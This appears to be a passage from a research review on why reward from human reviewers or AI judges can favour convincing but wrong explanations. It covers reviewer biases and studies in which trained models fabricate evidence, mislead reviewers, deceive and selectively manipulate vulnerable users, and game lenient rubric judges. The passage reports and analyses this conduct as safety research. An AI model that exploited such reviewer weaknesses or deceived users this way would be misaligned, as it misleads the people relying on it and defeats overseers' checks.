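The students may have assumed that all three diseases were equally common, in which case having one is more likely than having two. So Lombrozo told 144 other students the frequencies. In the most extreme version, 50 of the planet's 750 aliens had Tritchet's syndrome, while 610 had one of the other diseases and 620 had the other. If the diseases strike independently, about 67% of aliens have both of the common diseases and about 7% have Tritchet's, which makes the two-disease explanation ten times as likely. Even so, 7 of the 18 students who saw these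 figures (39%) found Tritchet's the more satisfying explanation. That sample was small, but 41% of 27 students did the same in a further experiment that showed them individual aliens instead of totals.

Across all the versions, the 144 students behaved roughly as though they started out thinking one cause four times as likely as two (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6) and then took proper account of the frequencies:

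odds of choosing one disease ≈ 4 × (probability of the one disease / probability of the other two together)

When the two-disease explanation was twice as probable, the formula gives odds of 2 to 1 in favor of the single disease, or 67%, which matches the share of participants who chose it. When the two-disease explanation was ten times as probable, the formula gives 29%, somewhat less than Lombrozo observed.

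Choosing the simple explanation also seems to have distorted people's memory of the evidence. In the experiment with individual aliens, about 7% of the aliens had Tritchet's syndrome. When the two-disease explanation was twice as probable, students who chose it estimated the frequency of Tritchet's at 8% on average, while those who chose Tritchet's alone estimated it at 19%. Their estimates for the other diseases showed no such error, so Lombrozo thinks the choice came before the overestimate.

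The preference for a single cause weakens when people are told how likely the two causes are to occur together. Most of Lombrozo's students could multiply two probabilities in a maths problem, but many apparently did not think to do it for the alien. When the two-disease explanation was one and a half times as probable, 61% chose the single disease. This fell to 17% when Lombrozo also stated how many aliens had each pair of diseases. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one helped much less, if at all, and 46% still chose the single disease. In *How Does Explanatory Virtue Determine Probability Estimation?*, Shimojo, Miwa and Terai (2020) also told 221 students the probability of having both diseases, and found that the number of causes then had no detectable effect.

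People may also like simple explanations for reasons unrelated to probability. In *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) had 233 adults rate similar explanations on a 100-point scale. The participants also estimated how common each disease or pair of diseases was and how often it would produce the symptoms. The simple explanation scored about 28 points higher than those estimates could account for, whether people were rating its probability or how satisfying it was. Another 233 adults received the numbers instead of estimating them. The unexplained advantage fell to 13 points for probability but only to 24 for satisfaction. A reviewer who picks the better of two answers is probably giving something closer to a satisfaction rating, so supplying good statistics might correct reviewers' beliefs more than their choices.

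Preferring a single cause is often reasonable. If each disease affects 50 of the 750 aliens, having one particular disease is 15 times as probable as having both of the others. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2018), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, attribute the preference to simple explanations usually starting out more probable. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo mention related work by the same team in which people preferred simplicity more strongly for physical events than for social ones, which may reflect a real difference between the two kinds of event.

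The pattern fails when the causes are common, or when one causes another. A catalyst can lose metal and collect by-products in the same run, so "blocked sites" may be too simple an explanation. For example, both decomposition and the product contributed to the slowdown of Stroek and Albrecht's iron catalyst.

### When people want more

Several experiments have found that people prefer more complex explanations. Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, describe a study by Zemla and colleagues (2017) that used real questions, such as why China's population had not fallen after 35 years of the one-child policy. One explanation was that ethnic minorities and rural families were exempt. Another was that people were living longer and wealthy couples could pay the fine. Participants preferred an explanation that combined the two.

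Lim and Oppenheimer propose that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains. They told 286 people about events such as a university's very good year, giving either one detail or three. People rated how complex a satisfying explanation would need to be on a nine-point scale, and the average was 4.95 for one detail and 5.59 for three. In a study of 253 people that used equally long descriptions, the gap was about as large between events with only good or only bad news and events with a mixture. The differences are small, and they concern what people expect from an explanation they have not yet read.

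A further 523 people rated explanations that other participants had written. For each unit of complexity, satisfaction rose by 0.52 points for the detailed events and 0.24 for the simple ones. So people preferred explanations whose complexity matched the event's to some extent, but they also liked complex explanations in general. However, nearly all of these explanations gave one or two causes, and the more complex ones described the same number of causes at greater length.

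This makes the two sets of results easier to reconcile, since Lombrozo counted causes and this experiment largely varied elaboration. People may like an explanation that gives few causes and describes them at length. The catalyst paragraph gives one cause and elaborates on it for four sentences.

People's preference for simple explanations also depends on how the causes and effects are related. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults compared simple and complex explanations. Their preference for simplicity was strongest when either one cause or two could explain two independent effects, as with the alien's symptoms. It was modest when either one cause or two causes acting together could explain a single effect, and it reversed in a third arrangement. A falling reaction rate is a single effect, so a reviewer may favour one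 cause for it less strongly than the alien experiments suggest.

People also notice when a cause is not enough to explain an effect. Wang and Zhu (2019), in *The Preference for Joint Attributions Over Contrast-Factor Attributions in Causal Contrast Situations*, asked 80 students why a boat had ended up where it did after a current and a wind both pushed it. At least 75% said the current and wind were jointly responsible. Few or none named only one of them, and a minority added the boat as an unnecessary third cause. A reviewer who knows the physics of a problem this well can reject an explanation that is too simple. In the catalyst example, blocked sites would be enough to slow the reaction, so this knowledge gives the reviewer no reason to object.

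An explanation can also be more convincing if it addresses rival explanations. Lim and Oppenheimer cite reviews by O'Keefe, who pooled the results of many persuasion experiments and found that people favour arguments that refute the opposing view over arguments that only acknowledge it. This is sensible if the refutation is sound. But a model that has only the rate curve cannot honestly refute leaching. It can only write that leaching remains possible, which would probably be less persuasive than falsely claiming to have excluded it.

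### Covering the observations

Shimojo and colleagues asked students to rate the probability that a patient had a given disease. The number of observations an explanation covers, which psychologists call its scope, affected the ratings much more than the number of causes did. In one experiment, with 89 students, the patient had two symptoms and the proposed cause explained one or both. Students gave higher probabilities when it explained both, and scope accounted for about 20% of the variation in their answers, compared with about 1% for the number of causes.

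Wide scope is a good sign when the observations are independent and a rival explanation could not easily account for some of them. The catalyst paragraph offers an explanation for the falling rate, the lower yield and the leftover reactant, but these are three descriptions of one fact. If a reaction slows down, less product forms and more reactant remains, whatever the cause, so loss of metal would explain all three equally well.

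In another of their experiments, 66 students judged a disease less probable if it would also cause a symptom that nobody had checked. Every patient had one observed symptom. Some of the proposed diseases caused only that symptom, while others also caused a second one that the doctor lacked the equipment to check. An unchecked symptom is evidence neither for nor against a disease, but it had a large effect on the students' judgments. Shimojo and colleagues note that earlier studies had found the same effect.

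This habit could do harm when reviewers judge mechanism explanations, because a useful explanation implies observations that nobody has made yet. The true explanation, leaching, implies that there is metal in the liquid. If the chemist has not tested the liquid, a reviewer with the students' habit would mark the explanation down for making that prediction. Blocked sites also imply something untested, that cleaning would restore the rate, but the false paragraph does not mention it. A model could therefore gain approval by leaving out the predictions that would let a chemist check its answer. However, nobody in these experiments was a chemist, and a chemist might give credit for a testable prediction.

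### A story that hangs together

Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked people how likely it was that the United States would break off diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union. As Lombrozo recounts, people gave a higher probability when the question said that the break followed a Soviet invasion of Poland. That cannot be right, because every case in which both events happen is also a case in which relations break down:

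P(invasion and break) = P(break) × P(invasion, given a break) ≤ P(break)

The invasion makes the break easier to believe by giving a reason for it. Psychologists call the mistake of judging two events together more probable than one of them alone the conjunction fallacy. Lombrozo also cites findings by Koehler that merely thinking up possible explanations for an event can make people judge it more probable.

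Pennington and Hastie (1988, 1992) found a related effect in jurors, whose verdicts depended partly on whether witnesses appeared in random order or in an order that followed the case's causal story. Reordering witnesses makes the events easier to follow but adds no evidence.

The catalyst paragraph also presents its steps in order: by-products form, stick to the metal and leave fewer free sites, and the reaction slows. If a careful chemist thought each of these four steps 80% likely, given the ones before it, the whole chain would be about 41% likely (0.8⁴). A fifth step could only lower that figure, but it might well make the paragraph more convincing. The honest alternative, "something is wrong with the catalyst", is more probable than any detailed story that implies it, but gives the chemist much less information.

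Readers have some reason to value coherence. When several witnesses who have never met give accounts that fit together, the simplest explanation is often that they are all describing what happened, because they could not have arranged the fit. A chemist gets the same kind of support if the metal test, the cleaning test and a microscope image all point to blocked sites. But the author of a single paragraph can arrange the fit, and a model can write an equally smooth story for each of the three causes, so the coherence of such a paragraph shows only that the mechanism is possible.

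### Analogies and the feeling of understanding

Griffin, Hildenbrand and Wiley, in *Do Analogies in Geoscience Textbooks Inflate Judgments of Understanding?*, discuss an earlier study by Jaeger and Wiley, *Reading an analogy can cause the illusion of comprehension* (2015). In that study, readers were overconfident mainly because those who had read an analogy did worse on the test. Jaeger and Wiley found no general rise in how well readers thought they understood, although their title might suggest one.

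Analogies do increase the feeling of understanding when they accompany single sentences. Griffin, Hildenbrand and Wiley showed 61 students 37 short statements from geology, such as that magma rises because it is less dense than solid rock. Half the students saw each statement with a brief analogy, which for magma was oil rising above vinegar in salad dressing. Students rated how likely they were to understand a short text on the subject, using a five-point scale. The average rating was 3.45 with the analogies and 2.96 without them. None of the 37 statements scored lower with its analogy, even though the analogies made the sentences longer and harder to read.

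Griffin, Jaeger and colleagues (2024), in *Analogies in Geology Textbooks May Create Illusions of Understanding*, had already found a similar rise in ratings among 76 students, from 2.62 to 3.24, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation. They report the effect as 1.02 standard deviations, but seem to have swapped this with the figure for how familiar the concepts felt. Students rarely gave a 4 or a 5 unless the sentence came with an analogy.

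The effect disappeared when 54 students read the same sentences inside textbook passages of about 1,000 words. Students who read the analogies expected the same test scores as students who did not. The analogies did not improve actual scores, and they probably lowered them for two of the six topics. Both groups expected about 1.2 more correct answers out of five than they got. However, *Effects of instructional analogies on illusions*, a project summary by Wiley, Griffin and colleagues, reports inflated judgments with passages of this length, but gives no figures. An AI-written explanation of a few sentences is closer to the single statements, while a long report is closer to the passages.

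Analogies can also make people worse at judging what they have understood. In *When Analogies Harm*, Wiley, Jaeger and colleagues (2018) had students read several science texts, predict their test score for each, and take the tests. They then calculated each student's correlation between predictions and scores. A student who can tell which texts they understood better gets a correlation close to 1, but studies of this kind usually find about 0.27.

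Nearly two-thirds of the students in the first two experiments, which had 83 and 98 participants, said they had judged their understanding by superficial signs such as how interesting the text was or how well they remembered it. When the texts contained analogies, these students' judgments correlated negatively, on average, with their test scores, so they tended to do worst on the topics they thought they understood best. This happened even in the second experiment, where the analogies improved test scores. Analogies did not have this effect on students who judged by whether they could explain the process.

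Those students had chosen their own way of judging, so in a third experiment Wiley and colleagues assigned one at random. All 100 students read texts with analogies. Students told to consider whether they could explain the process better predicted which tests they would do well on than students told to consider interest, ease and familiarity. The difference was statistically significant on the main measure of accuracy but not on two others.

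An analogy is most useful when the writer shows which parts correspond and when the comparison leads to a prediction that someone can check. The parking analogy meets neither condition. It illustrates blocked sites clearly, but a car park can also lose capacity because someone has dug up the spaces, which would be a good analogy for leaching. A reviewer who pictures the full car park may feel that the reactor now makes sense, without having learned anything about whether blocking or leaching occurred.

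These geology experiments show that students' sense of understanding an explanation is a poor measure of how well they understand it. They do not show that analogies make people believe false mechanisms, because all the texts were meant to be correct and the students rated their own understanding, not whether the texts were true. The finding still matters for training, because a rubric may give points for clarity, and a reviewer can easily mistake an explanation that feels clear for one that is clear.

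Reading someone else's explanation may be particularly likely to make people overestimate their own understanding. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as toilets and sewing machines. The ratings fell after people tried to write out how the devices worked, and rose again after they read an expert's explanation. Rozenblit and Keil took the second rise as a sign that people had understood the expert. Griffin, Hildenbrand and Wiley doubt this, because the students they tested greatly overestimated how much they had understood from expert explanations.

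### Irrelevant detail from a lower-level science

Pictures can add to the feeling of understanding. Wiley and colleagues describe an experiment by Ikeda and colleagues (2013) in which students read a text about depression with or without brain scans. Those who saw the scans thought they had understood more, but did no better on the test.

Words about the brain can have a similar effect. Weisberg and colleagues (2008) showed people psychology findings, each with a good or bad explanation. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* reports that the good explanations gave a reason for the finding, while the bad ones only restated it. Half of each kind also contained neuroscience that added nothing to the explanation. The first of their three experiments had 81 novices.

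Unlike the other experiments described here, this work also compared novices with experts. Novices rated explanations higher when they contained the irrelevant neuroscience, especially when the explanations were bad. According to *Idea Technology and Ideology*, experts thought the same neuroscience made the good explanations worse. Experts could presumably see that it explained nothing, while novices took it as a sign that the writer knew the subject.

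Weisberg's group found the effect again in further experiments, which helped narrow down its cause. People shown a good and a bad explanation side by side generally chose the good one, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience. Any reference to the brain was enough, even without technical jargon. Hopkins and colleagues (2016) found the same preference in several other sciences whenever an explanation referred to smaller parts or more basic processes. They concluded that people are drawn to "reductive" detail in general, even when it is irrelevant to the logic of the explanation.

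The last sentence of the catalyst paragraph is an example. When a molecule binds to a metal surface, its orbitals (the regions its electrons occupy) typically overlap with those of the metal, so the sentence only repeats, in terms of electrons, that the by-products stuck, and gives no reason to think they did. *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* makes the same criticism of the neuroscience in the original experiment, which mostly restated what the reader already knew in new terms. It also cites evidence that people prefer longer explanations and explanations that add an empty label. A model could exploit the preference for labels by calling the slowdown "progressive site attenuation".

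Lower-level detail can be informative, because real mechanisms consist of smaller parts and someone who can describe those parts correctly is more likely to know the subject. One test is to delete the detail and see whether the explanation's predictions change. Deleting the sentence about orbitals changes none of the catalyst paragraph's predictions. If that sentence had said that the by-products bind too strongly for heating below 300°C to remove them, deleting it would lose a prediction that a chemist could test.

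A chemist would probably cross out the sentence about orbitals, just as Weisberg's experts marked down the irrelevant neuroscience. But the bad explanations in those experiments were circular, which a careful reader can detect from the text alone. The claim that by-products blocked the active sites is not circular, so an expert with only the text could not reject it on those grounds.

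## Training experiments with human approval as the reward

To test whether training a model for people's approval makes its wrong answers harder to reject, experimenters need questions with known answers. They also have to measure the model's correctness and its reviewers' verdicts separately, before and after training.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) had already shown that answers can win human approval without being true. The model had to support each answer with a quotation from a web page, and a reward model picked the best of 16 attempts. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, human raters found 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported by the quotation. When raters compared the same answers with lists of right and wrong ones, they found only 22.2% truthful and informative. For example, when asked what drinking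 Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan.

The raters' comments suggest that they knew such answers were not literally true and so were not really fooled. Before this training, the model scored 21.2% for truthful and informative answers, so the training did not lower that score either.

### Two tasks with known answers

The most direct test is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024). They trained two small models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on reading and programming.

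In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Three to five people had established the right answer by reading the passage without a time limit, and the other option was the wrong answer with the most votes. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. The program counted as correct if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, an average of 34 per problem.

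Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards: correctness, which is what developers want; a human rating, given by a reviewer with limited time; and a proxy reward, which is an inexpensive approximation of the human rating.

The reading experiment used two reward models as proxies for human approval. One was fitted to people's verdicts on answers and arguments from the same task. The other was a general model fitted to choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two AI models.

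For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model, so they watched how people checked programs. Because people typically wrote two or three simple tests, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest supplied tests and 0 otherwise. This crude reward correlated with reviewers' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63), and more strongly than actual correctness did (0.49).

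In the final review, 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, judged the reading answers, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. Wen and colleagues had hired more people but dismissed those who did poorly or carelessly in practice rounds. The readers had three minutes and could consult the passage, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read in full. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

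### What reviewers approved after training

Approval rose in all three experiments, while correctness hardly improved.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
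| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that reviewers accepted as right. Each of these rates comes from about 100 questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the questions cannot explain the rise. In the first experiment, reviewers accepted more than half of these wrong answers after training.

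The table also shows roughly where the extra approval came from. A reviewer can err by approving a wrong answer or by rejecting a right one. If the share of right answers stays the same, then

rise in approved wrong answers = (rise in approval + rise in error rate) / 2

where each term is a share of all answers. For programming this gives 14.35 points, so essentially all the extra approval went to wrong programs. With the general reward model, wrong answers account for 8.4 of the 9.4 points. With the reward model for the reading task, approved wrong answers rose by 10.8 points while total approval rose by only 6.0, so reviewers must also have approved fewer right answers than before.

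Carelessness does not seem to explain the higher error rates. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% of the readers in one experiment and 76% in the other, and for nine of the ten programmers. With so few programmers, their result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

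### How the wrong answers became more convincing

The model invented evidence before training too, but reviewers often found it irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, the invented evidence fitted the answer better. One question was about the effects of redirecting money to open-access journals, which are free to read. The model wrongly answered that publishers would gain funds. Before training, it gave a loose argument about publishers' costs. After training, it gave what looked like quotations from the passage, with many figures for economic gains, and a reviewer cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

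The trained model sometimes picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even a reviewer who checked them against the text. Its arguments for wrong answers usually supported the same answer throughout, whereas the untrained model contradicted itself more often. In one case the untrained model argued for option A and then concluded in favour of B, which reviewers noticed. The trained model's errors of causal reasoning were also harder to spot.

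In the catalyst example, such an argument might include the falling rate as evidence of blocked sites, along with a made-up cleaning test that a reviewer would have to take on trust.

The trained model's wrong programs had fewer separate, named parts and more tangled logic, so reviewers relied more on running tests. One of these programs passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The reviewer rejected the untrained model's program for the same problem, which failed the reviewer's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

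Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe did little better than guessing on the model trained for human approval, although a similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a trigger.

### Training on correctness instead

To test whether any further training would have made the model more persuasive, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with correctness as the reward and had people review the results on 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness improved. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had under the proxy rewards. Reinforcement learning as such therefore does not explain the main result.

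The control is less informative about explanations. In the reading task, it rewarded the model for choosing the right option, regardless of its argument. Reviewers generally found these arguments unconvincing and often marked them as "unsure". A model trained this way might name the right cause of a slowdown but explain it badly. The experiment did not include a reward for accurate arguments, which would be closer to what a chemist wants.

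### What the reward model could see

The most serious criticism concerns the reading experiments. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may account for much of the result. Neither reward model was given the passage when scoring answers during training, so each could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

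The model in training saw only the opening of each passage. The critics used GPT-4o to check whether these openings contained enough information to settle the question, and it classified about 88% as insufficient. The model in training therefore had much more opportunity to learn to argue well than to learn to answer correctly.

With the general reward model, Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original training pattern, in which the proxy reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model that reasoned before answering, and changed the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose to about 70%, compared with about 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the passage made a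 large difference, but the newer model or the new instructions also mattered.

The human reviews were not repeated, so nobody knows whether the remaining wrong answers had become more convincing. Even if they had, higher accuracy might outweigh the effect. Suppose that training raised accuracy from 50% to 70%, but also raised the false positive rate (the share of wrong answers that reviewers approve) from 45% to 70%. Wrong answers that reviewers approved would still fall from 22.5% of all answers to 21%.

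Wen and colleagues reply that they withheld the passage on purpose, to imitate reviewers who have no time to check a long source, and that shortening inputs is common in training. This is a weak defence of their claim to have tested a standard method, because a developer who wanted correct answers would normally supply the text that contains them. But the flawed experiment may be more relevant to mechanism explanations. A reviewer who has only the rate curve is much like a reward model without the passage, and a model with no metal test to consult is like one that has seen only the passage's opening. The comparison is imperfect because the reading model had to pick one of two answers, while a model explaining the slowdown could say that several causes fit the curve.

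The programming result has held up better, which makes it the stronger half of the evidence. However, the training cut off the end of about a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would be surprised if these faults explained most of the effect, but they did not rerun the experiment. The reward also came from two automatic tests that imitated human checking, not from human approval.

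On both tasks, reviewers might have caught many of the errors they missed with an hour instead of three or ten minutes. Wen and colleagues also did not compare reviewers of different ability. Today's much stronger models would get more of these questions right, but might also give more persuasive arguments for their wrong answers. No one appears to have repeated the human reviews with the corrected training or with a leading laboratory's current model. Neither task involved explaining a mechanism. The readers could in principle find the answer in the passage and the programmers could run the code, whereas a chemist reading an explanation of a slowdown usually has no such check.

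### Satisfaction before the outcome is known

In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues tested a similar reward, in which a user rates advice before finding out whether it was right. They trained chatbots to help customers choose between three products. Only the chatbot could see each product's features. A larger language model played the customer and supplied the training preferences, so the reward was an imitation of human satisfaction. During training, satisfaction rose while the real value of the customers' choices fell sharply.

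Liang and colleagues then tested the result on 200 people. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate satisfaction, and half used one trained on ratings that the simulated customer gave after learning more about the purchase. Participants rated the two chatbots almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5, before they learned whether their product met their needs. Afterwards, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. Of the first chatbot's users, 64% regretted their decision, compared with 23% of the second's.

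The study measured usefulness on a scale where buying nothing scored 0, buying an unsuitable product scored −1, and buying the cheapest suitable product scored 1. The first chatbot averaged −0.16, so its users would have done better, on average, to buy nothing. Its on-the-spot ratings were indistinguishable from those of a chatbot that averaged 0.43.

A follow-up study, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), varied what the chatbot knew about a feature the customer wanted, such as an 8K screen. When the chatbot had no information about the feature, it claimed the product had it in 20.9% of cases before training for satisfaction and 84.5% afterwards. When it had been told the feature was missing, it still claimed the product had it in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% afterwards.

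The test behind the first pair of figures is closer to mechanism explanation, where a model usually lacks the observation that would settle the question. The model could answer "I don't know" in that test, but it did so far less often after training.

Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's internal beliefs from the probabilities of its answers to multiple-choice questions about the products. Training changed these estimates much less than it changed what the model told customers, so ignorance of the facts does not explain the change in its statements. Literally true but misleading statements also became more common, and after training they harmed customers' choices more than any other form of misleading language. A catalyst explanation could mislead in the same way by accurately describing the evidence for blocked sites without mentioning leaching.

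These chatbots had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and an AI model judged what they had claimed. Misleading language increased much less on questions unlike those used in training, mostly by 4 to 10 percentage points.

Preference training can also affect whether an explanation reveals how the model reached its answer. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) describes prompts that contained solutions the model was not supposed to use. The solutions improved its performance, but its explanations seldom mentioned them, so the explanations were unfaithful rather than false. Guiding the model with a reward model widened the gap between using the solutions and mentioning them.

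Average results may hide some of the harm. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, only 2% of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. The models learned to identify and manipulate those users while treating the rest appropriately. If the same happened with explanations, a check by skilled chemists might find nothing wrong with a model that misled less experienced ones. Carroll is also one of the critics of the reading experiment, who dispute its evidence but accept that training for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

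### Rewarding persuasion itself

Some experimenters have rewarded changes in belief directly. The largest such study with real people is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Almost 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with AI models assigned to move them towards a particular position. Participants gave their opinions on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

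In one part of the study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how each reply would change a person's opinion. A language model then generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the reward model selected the one with the highest predicted persuasiveness. This is best-of-n sampling, which Gao and colleagues used for their over-optimisation curves.

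In open models without a developer's own conversational training, this selection increased persuasion by 2.32 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Training the same models to imitate persuasive conversations instead raised accuracy by 4.89 points, with no clear gain in persuasion. The loss of accuracy therefore came with selection for changed opinions and was not a general result of adapting the models to political argument. In models that developers had already trained extensively, selection had a smaller effect on persuasion, perhaps because their possible replies were more alike.

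Replies were more persuasive when they contained more factual claims of any kind, but falsehood itself does not seem to have persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues explicitly told one model to use invented information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. They also found no sign that inaccurate claims helped once they accounted for the total number of claims. Models may instead make inaccurate claims because they pack in more information than they can get right.

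An explanation of a slow reaction could go wrong in the same way. If reviewers reward detail, training may produce more statements about orbitals, by-products and binding energies, and therefore more errors, even if reviewers don't reward the errors themselves. However, selection reduced accuracy only slightly in this study, and an AI model with web search did most of the fact-checking, though its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

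Experiments with simulated audiences have found larger effects. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small models to act as prosecutors in historical trials at London's Old Bailey. Each prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to convince an AI juror, and its reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror's belief in guilt rose. When the juror started with a 10% belief in guilt, invented claims rose from about one per trial before training to more than six afterwards.

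Honest methods, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief. But the reward did not depend on whether a method was honest, so training could strengthen whichever kind was easier to find. Training also made the models worse at recognising invented claims when Wei and colleagues asked them whether those claims were true. Asking a model to check its own explanation may therefore become less useful the longer it is trained to persuade.

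El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a similar pattern in simulated sales, elections and social media. In the election simulation, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Both figures are relative increases, so the rise in disinformation could amount to a small number of false statements if the starting level was low.

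Rewarding persuasion differs from rewarding approval because a persuader usually has a fixed position to defend. The prosecutor had to argue for guilt whatever the evidence, and the political models could not switch sides. A model explaining why a reaction is slow can change its answer, and if reviewers tend to recognise the true cause, giving it is one way to win their approval. Persuasion experiments remove this incentive to give the true cause, so they probably overstate the damage that training for approval would do where reviewers know the subject well. The incentive is weak anyway where reviewers cannot tell the possible causes apart, and a model can then gain more by making one cause sound convincing than by finding the right one.

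## Training experiments with AI judges and rubrics as the reward

An AI judge with a rubric can grade answers far faster than a person, so developers can train against it for longer. But the judge may misread an answer, and the rubric may leave out something that matters. Using a better judge fixes only the misreading.

### From criteria to a score

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for the reward that covers both wanted and unwanted features. Each criterion has a weight w, which is positive for a wanted feature and negative for an unwanted one. The judge sets g to 1 if the answer has the feature and to 0 if it does not. Then

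reward = [ Σ w · g (wanted features) + Σ |w| · (1 − g) (unwanted features) ] / Σ |w| (all features)

An answer with every wanted feature and no unwanted ones earns 1.

Suppose the judge has only the rate curve of the slowing reaction and a rubric with three criteria. One answer is that by-products blocked the active sites, followed by "Other causes were considered and excluded." An honest answer is that the curve fits three causes and that the liquid should be tested for metal.

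| Criterion | Weight | Blocked sites, careful judge | Blocked sites, lenient judge | Honest answer, either judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names one cause and explains how it slows the reaction | 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Explains why another cause does not fit | 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Overstates how certain the cause is | −2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reward | | 5/10 = 0.5 | 10/10 = 1.0 | 2/10 = 0.2 |

The lenient judge accepts the empty sentence about other causes, which doubles the reward. The careful judge makes no mistakes but still scores the honest answer lowest, because the rubric has no criterion for naming a decisive test. If one were added with a weight of 5, the careful judge would score the honest answer higher, at 0.47 to 0.33, but the lenient judge would score it lower, at 0.47 to 0.67. An answer that gave leaching as the cause in the same style would earn the same rewards as the one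 that gave blocked sites, whichever was true.

In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the model wrote 16 answers to each question, and training made the answers that scored above the average for that question more likely.

### A weak judge and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions. They trained on each set once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger, more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the results against the same rubrics but took no part in the training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

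Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues identified the criteria that the judge credited but had not at the previous check. They calculated the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% for medicine and from 63% to 75% for science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% for medicine and between 19% and 28% for science, with no upward trend.

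The model did improve under the weak judge. The panel's average score for its medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450. But the weak judge's scores kept rising almost to the end of training, long after the panel's had leveled off. This plateau in the panel's scores may account for part of the increase from 39% to 65%, since a model that has stopped improving earns few new credits that it deserves. It would not explain why the weak judge's scores kept rising.

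Larger models were no less prone to this. Models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters also started at about 39% on the medical questions and rose by about 25 points, although the panel scored their answers higher overall.

Results were similar on HealthBench, which uses physician-written rubrics. The model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. Mahmoud and colleagues report a 25% loss, which does not match their own scores. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score.

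The panel consists of three other AI models, which may be wrong when they reject a criterion as missing from the answer. They agree with human experts only somewhat better than the weak judge does, scoring about 80 compared with 75 on a 100-point measure. But counting only unanimous rejections probably misses some undeserved credits. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each combination of model, judge and subject only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

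### How the judges went wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues had AI models sort all 53,447 undeserved credits by type of error. In 36% of cases, the judge gave credit for meeting only part of a compound criterion. For example, if a criterion asked for the cause of a slowdown and the evidence against a rival cause, the judge would give full credit for the cause alone. The judges' instructions said to give credit only if an answer met every part, so vague instructions don't explain these errors. But yes-or-no marking doesn't allow half credit, and Shan and Shao describe such checklists as easy to add up but coarse.

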